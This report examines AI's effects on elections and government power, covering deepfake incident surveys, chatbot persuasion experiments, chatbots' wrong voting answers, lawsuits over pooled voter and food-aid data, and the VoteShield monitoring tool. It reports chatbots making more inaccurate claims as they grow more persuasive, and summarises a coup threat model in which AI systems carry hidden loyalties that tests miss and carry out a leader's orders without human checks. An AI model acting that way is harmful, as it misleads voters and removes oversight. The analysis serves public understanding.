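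Their explanation is that the hard part has always been distributing falsehoods and getting people to believe them, since people mostly accept the ones that suit what they already believe. The Kentucky tweet is a good example. Their cost estimates address the group's concern about scale less convincingly, because hiring an actor for one recording is affordable but hiring people to write thousands of different messages is not.

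The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body based in Switzerland, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from a larger set of cases. Its 2025 paper, *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide*, counted 215 incidents across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024. Four-fifths of the countries had at least one. Candidates and parties produced a quarter of the incidents and foreign actors a fifth, while almost half had no known source. Reports described AI's role as harmful in 69 per cent of the incidents.

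That figure doesn't contradict Kapoor and Narayanan's, because they judged the intent behind each use, while the panel recorded how others had described AI's role. Inga Trauthig, who led the panel's analysis, used language close to Protect Democracy's when she said that AI was "often amplifying existing problems". The panel also acknowledged in its press release that the effect on any particular election is hard to measure. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* describes the panel's total as "just 215 instances" of deepfake disinformation, although the panel also counted other political uses of AI.

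Both collections include only uses that somebody noticed and reported, so they probably miss many private messages and calls. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* argues that there is too little data to call 2024 either an AI election or a false alarm. The evidence supports the group's prediction that AI would mostly serve familiar tactics, but offers less support for the prediction that it would make those tactics substantially worse.

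### Chatbots that change minds

The group's 2023 argument was mainly about content that people make with AI and send to others. It didn't cover voters' own conversations with AI. In December 2025, two large sets of experiments suggested that such conversations can change political views.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study published in Nature. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Harris or Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. Political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, though that is a different measure. Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, a pattern that also appeared in Canada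 and Poland.

The second study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* and involved almost 77,000 British adults and 19 AI models. It found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Telling models to use facts and evidence worked better than telling them to use stories or moral appeals. Tailoring the argument to the individual, a common fear, added less than one point.

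The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to focus on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of the added persuasiveness, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. The researchers also made a small open model about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose its most convincing replies. That weakens the case for relying on AI companies' election rules, since a campaign running its own model doesn't have to follow them.

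But the participants were paid, and their conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues question how many people would choose to have a long political discussion with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign videos on three American policy issues, and reports no evidence that the chatbot was more persuasive.

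Canvassers have long used doorstep conversations to persuade voters. AI could make such conversations cheap enough to offer to every voter, which still fits the idea of amplification. But the experiments weaken the group's reason for playing down attempts to change votes. In 2023 the group was thinking of a single fake video, and a sustained argument full of plausible facts may work better.

### Wrong answers and the 2026 midterms

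Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a report for NPR, McQue (2026) cites a Pew survey that found about half of American adults use chatbots and 42 per cent of those users search for information with them. The report also describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, in which 14 per cent of answers about voting logistics in October 2026 were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

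Anthropic, which makes Claude, said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got similar results on the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Such errors matter because registration deadlines, postal voting rules and polling places differ between states and often between counties. A voter who gets last year's rules or another state's can miss a deadline or go to the wrong place, as States United's *AI and Elections* points out. The test didn't measure how many voters did either. The problem was familiar by 2026, as AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* had found in early 2024 that leading models could not consistently give accurate and complete answers.

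Protect Democracy's 2023 argument focused on people who set out to interfere in elections, so it largely missed this danger. Schneidman's advice four months later addressed it. A chatbot that followed that advice would have sent voters to an official source, or declined to answer, whenever it could not be reliably accurate.

In its main report on the midterms, *Executive Override* (2026), the group was more worried about the government than about AI. Berwick, Marsden and Florence argue that the Trump administration was using federal power to deceive voters, disrupt the election and deny fair results. Neither the subtitle nor the opening summary mentions AI. In a July update that also focused on officials, Protect Democracy warned that Bill Pulte, the interim intelligence chief, might "fabricate evidence of fraud", and that federal agencies were intimidating news outlets.

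This fits the group's 2023 advice to keep AI in perspective. It then expected AI to amplify dangers that came largely from online trolls and foreign governments, whereas an intelligence chief can give a false claim official authority without a convincing deepfake. Berwick and colleagues were still confident that the election could be protected if "people in key roles follow the law", because state and local officials run it in all 50 states.

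## AI and government power: removing human checks or strengthening them

Protect Democracy's 2023 work on AI was mostly about false content reaching voters. On the web page of its AI for Democracy Action Lab (AI-DAL), the group also argues that AI could help a leader expand executive power.

A president's order to carry out a repressive programme has to pass through procedures that limit what one person can do and let others see how the decision was made. A long chain of people then has to carry it out. A lawyer may refuse to approve it, a manager may delay it, and a clerk may tell a reporter. If the government replaces these people with AI because they are "inefficient", the president no longer needs their cooperation. Protect Democracy calls the existing safeguards "far from a fail safe". It asks readers to imagine their removal but doesn't cite a government that has removed them.

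Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make a similar argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. Anyone trying to seize power has always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If AI loyal to one leader could do those jobs, a very small group could take over even an established democracy. Davidson and colleagues also warn that developers could give an AI system a hidden loyalty that tests miss, and that a few officials could have access to much stronger AI than anyone else.

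Their scenario needs AI that can replace soldiers and senior staff. Protect Democracy's scenario could involve much simpler technology, such as software that picks names from a list of benefit claimants and sends letters cutting off their benefits.

### Whether officials resist

Officials often comply. The Justice Department demanded full voter rolls from at least 49 states and Washington, D.C., and at least 18 states had handed them over by June 2026, according to Protect Democracy's *Protecting voter privacy and the integrity of U.S. elections* (2026). Others refused, and the department sued them. But state officials don't work for the president, who can't dismiss them, so their refusals are weak evidence of what federal employees would do. A few willing officials can also be enough to get around a legal limit, as in the Iran-Contra affair, when they evaded Congress's restrictions without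 any help from AI.

The check can still work if most people comply, because one person can expose a secret order. If each person who knows about an order has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent when five people know and about 87 per cent when 100 know. This assumes that people decide independently, but in practice they take cues from colleagues and superiors, so the benefit of having more people know is probably smaller.

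The same friction also slows lawful policies that a president promised voters, and an official who blocks such a policy isn't protecting democracy. The group doesn't specify which jobs a government could safely automate. Copying records is a better candidate for automation than a decision that an official could lawfully decline to make.

### Whether AI would obey

Developers can build an AI system to refuse unlawful orders, and the government can log every instruction the system receives. Such a log could be better evidence than an official's memory, but it helps only if someone outside the leader's control can read it and act on it. Whoever runs the system may also be able to change its instructions or swap it for one that complies, which is faster and much harder to notice than replacing hundreds of civil servants.

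Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If one copy wrongly accepts an order, the copies in every other office may accept it too, although a reliable refusal would be just as widespread. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check for hidden loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

As an alternative, Protect Democracy prefers to give officials AI tools that help them analyse information while they continue to make the decisions. But an official may still trust a wrong answer. Anthony Nel, a Texas voter, had been a citizen for more than a decade when a federal data system flagged him as a potential noncitizen, and within thirty days he was off the voter rolls.

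### Why pooled data matters

When states and agencies hold records separately, a leader who wants a list of people to target has to get data from each of them, and any of them can object. Pooling the records removes many of these chances to object, and AI reduces the number of staff needed to search and match the data. Protect Democracy's *Technology, data & democracy* warns that the federal government is building a "panopticon" by combining separate records in an "AI-enabled database".

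Protect Democracy's *Protecting SNAP beneficiaries from government overreach* (2025) lists possible abuses, including tracking people with disabilities, following individuals through licence plate readers and listing people by sexual orientation. These are mostly warnings about what the government could do. The government's stated reason for pooling data is efficiency. In March 2025 Trump signed an executive order titled "Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos". Matching records can catch real fraud, so the group's case depends on the need to limit who can use the data and for what.

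Protect Democracy has challenged two of these data demands in court. Both suits rely mainly on privacy and administrative law, so the plaintiffs didn't have to prove that the government would use AI.

### The food-aid suit

The Agriculture Department told state agencies on May 6, 2025 that it must have unfettered access to their data on the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps tens of millions of people buy food. Protect Democracy and other legal groups filed *Pallek v. Rollins* on May 22 for four recipients, an anti-hunger charity and a privacy organisation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Pallek v. Rollins*, they alleged violations of three laws:

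- The Privacy Act restricts how federal agencies keep and share personal records.
- The Paperwork Reduction Act sets procedures for collecting information from the public.
- The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary agency decisions.

The plaintiffs asked for an emergency order but withdrew the request in June after the government said it would not collect data until it had published a required privacy notice. The department published the notice on June 23 and renewed its demand. The plaintiffs then argued that the notice allowed disclosures that the food-aid law forbids. Judge Jia Cobb denied a second emergency request on July 23. Both sides asked for a final judgment in August, but the case ended on June 29, 2026, with an agreement to dismiss it. The docket lists no ruling on whether the demand was lawful.

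A group of states got further with a separate suit, which they filed on July 28, 2025, winning a preliminary injunction on October 15, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *SNAP Data Demand*. Law360's *State of California et al v. United States Department of Agriculture* reports that the judge broadened the injunction in February 2026. It bars the U.S. Department of Agriculture from cutting off food-aid funding to 21 states and Washington, D.C. Some states outside that suit had already begun to provide data.

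### The voter database suit

Protect Democracy, the ACLU and other groups filed *Common Cause v. Department of Justice* on April 21, 2026, on behalf of Common Cause, a voting rights nonprofit, and individual voters. The Justice Department wanted unredacted voter rolls, with details such as Social Security and driver's licence numbers. It planned to check the rolls against SAVE, a Homeland Security system for checking citizenship, and have states remove flagged voters within 45 days. The plaintiffs argued that the plan violated the Administrative Procedure Act, the separation of powers and the states' role in running elections, according to Democracy Docket's *DOJ National Voter Roll Database Challenge*.

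SAVE's errors were central to the dispute. The government had used the expanded system to check more than 67 million registered voters. The system flagged thousands as potential noncitizens, but investigations found that many were citizens, according to *In blow to Trump, federal judge blocks DHS from using citizenship database*, Democracy Docket's report on an earlier ruling in a separate case.

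Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled for the plaintiffs on October 9. According to the ACLU's *Common Cause v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she held that no statute authorised the policy and that it violated the Privacy Act and the Paperwork Reduction Act. She also held that the department had acted arbitrarily by ignoring the risk that states would remove citizens from their voter rolls. Rivas (2026) reported in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade* that the ruling barred the department from using rolls that states had already handed over as part of the programme.

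The government appealed on October 16. On November 2, Sooknanan refused to suspend the ruling during the appeal (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). The case supports part of Protect Democracy's argument about human checks. States that refused to share their data kept it out while courts considered the programme, but voters in the other states had to rely on a judge to limit the use of data the government already held.

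### The AI for Democracy Action Lab

AI-DAL helps develop AI tools for civic use, with partners in state and local government and civil society. It also develops policy against harmful uses of AI, based on constitutional principles such as checks and balances and privacy. Protect Democracy gives no start date on the lab's page. It lists VoteShield, the 2023 article on election threats, the advice to AI companies and the Wisconsin law there. Much of the list is earlier work that the lab builds on, and none of it is a new civic tool that the lab helped create.

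It does include the food-aid suit and one for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which is challenging a new immigration policy. According to Protect Democracy, the policy targets technology researchers, advocates and people who work on online safety. These people are not among the officials who carry out orders, but some can expose misuse of technology that those officials miss or hide.

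VoteShield, the group's software for monitoring voter registration files, has the longest track record of anything on the list, so it is the best test of the group's claim that AI can strengthen human checks.

### How VoteShield works

The group started VoteShield in 2017, after learning that Russia had targeted American election systems the year before. Security experts told the group that they worried most about voter registration databases. An intruder who changed addresses could send postal ballots to the wrong homes and cause confusion at polling places.

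Royston, Greenberg and colleagues, in *Anomaly Detection and Automated Labeling for Voter Registration File Changes*, a 2021 paper by the VoteShield team, describe the method using files from Iowa:

1. VoteShield takes regular copies of a state's voter file. Iowa's secretary of state uploaded one every week.
2. It compares each copy with the previous one and looks for seven kinds of change. These are new registrations, removals, activations, deactivations, and changes of name, address or party. A deactivated voter can still vote in most states, but officials may later remove that person from the rolls.
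3. It counts each kind of change by county and period, and converts the count to a daily rate per 1,000 voters so that large and small counties are comparable.
4. It scores how unusual each rate is and alerts election officials and the group's analysts.
5. The analysts consider the election calendar and normal maintenance. If the problem seems credible, they take it up with officials, who decide whether to correct the file.

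The simplest effective score compares a county with the others over about five weeks. The formula is *z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*, where *x* is the county's deactivation rate, *μ* is the average rate and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much rates normally vary. If counties deactivate an average of 0.2 voters per 1,000 a day, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a county that deactivates 0.8 per 1,000 scores 6. This works better than comparing a county with its own past, which mainly detects routine events such as the address-confirmation postcards that Iowa sends each February.

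A more complex method, matrix factorisation, puts the rates in a table *M*, with a row for each county and a column for each period. It finds two smaller tables, *P* and *Q*, whose product *PQ*ᵀ reproduces the regular patterns in *M*. The largest values of *M* − *PQ*ᵀ are the changes those patterns explain least well.

### What the 2021 paper found

Royston and colleagues had no examples of malicious changes to test the methods on, so they made artificial ones. They raised 1 per cent of the entries in each table by varying amounts and counted how many of each method's top 20 picks were altered entries. A higher score in the table below means a method found more altered entries across the sizes of increase tested.

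| Type of change | Compared with other counties | Matrix factorisation | Compared with the county's own past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deactivation | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Address | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Name | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Removal | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Activation | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| Registration | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Party | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.06 |

The comparison with other counties did best on most types of change, though it is an ordinary statistical method that most people wouldn't call AI. The test was also easier than real monitoring because Royston and colleagues knew that each table contained more than 20 altered entries, while an analyst doesn't know whether there are any. They therefore treated the results as evidence that the methods can suggest cases worth reviewing, not as proof that the methods can detect an attack.

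In mid-2019, four Iowa counties misunderstood a mailing about a school board election and wrongly deactivated several hundred voters. VoteShield detected the mistake, and the counties corrected it within a few weeks. Royston and colleagues later ranked all 14,751 combinations of county and period by how unusual their deactivations were, and three of their methods placed these cases near the top.

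Royston and colleagues also tested a machine-learning model meant to reduce false alarms by recognising routine maintenance. With help from the secretary of state's office, they labelled 184 groups of deactivations with one of four causes. The model used information about the voters in each group, such as their age and voting history. Only a fifth of the groups were held back for testing, and the model labelled 89.2 per cent of these correctly, or about 33 out of 37. Always guessing the most common label would have been right for about 54 per cent of the full set.

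The model attributed the four counties' wrongful deactivations to a routine type of mailing, with 95 to 99.5 per cent confidence. Royston and colleagues had proposed treating changes as less suspicious when the model identified their cause with high confidence. Applied automatically, that rule could have hidden the one real error they had. They replied that the changes would still stand out because counties normally process such mailings during large statewide events. A person or another part of the software would have to check the timing.

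### Reach, results and false alarms

VoteShield was in use in 14 states in 2019, according to Government Technology's *Nonprofit's Free App Flags Suspicious Changes to Voter Rolls*, and covered 19 in the 2020 election. The group still runs it but doesn't say on its technology page how many states it now covers.

Protect Democracy's *VoteShield and BallotShield* (2021) says VoteShield "successfully protected" the databases in those 19 states, but its examples support a more modest claim. In one swing state, a jurisdiction wrongly made tens of thousands of voters inactive, which would have stopped them from automatically receiving postal ballots. The group learned of the mistake from the secretary of state rather than from VoteShield, which was useful afterwards for confirming that officials had restored the voters. BallotShield, a related tool that tracks postal ballots, did more in another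 case, when the group alerted a state to a very high rate of ballots rejected over signatures.

False alarms are common in this kind of monitoring because unusual changes often have innocent causes. The group's software once flagged 122 ballots going to a single building, which turned out to be a convent. Quinn Raymond, who manages VoteShield, said in Governing's *Election Tech Monitors Voter Records, Helps Secure Midterms* that anyone's first instinct would be to suspect fraud. If VoteShield flagged just 1 per cent of the combinations in the Iowa study, reviewers would have almost 150 cases to check for deactivations alone. Too many alerts would waste officials' time and could make them less careful with the serious ones.

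### VoteShield and the federal database

VoteShield and the Justice Department's programme both collected voter files from many states and used software to look for problems. Iowa was VoteShield's early partner and later gave the department its unredacted rolls, so the state's consent can't explain why one programme would be acceptable and the other not.

VoteShield uses public records and can't alter them, while the department sought confidential identifiers and, as Sooknanan found, had no statutory authority for its policy. VoteShield mostly looks for changes that could wrongly keep people from voting, while the department was looking for people who shouldn't be on the rolls. Supporters of the federal programme could reasonably say that both are part of keeping an accurate list. But a wrong flag in VoteShield takes an official time to check, whereas a wrong match in SAVE can deprive a citizen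 of the right to vote, especially if a state has 45 days to act and the federal government is pressing it to remove the person.

Using public data still carries risks. Raymond warned that partisan groups analyse the same files and use innocent discrepancies to attack election officials. Royston and colleagues also planned to have their model predict the cause of each voter's change, which would shift VoteShield from finding patterns across a county towards judging individuals. If Protect Democracy began sending states lists of voters to remove, its work would be much harder to distinguish from the programme it is fighting in court.
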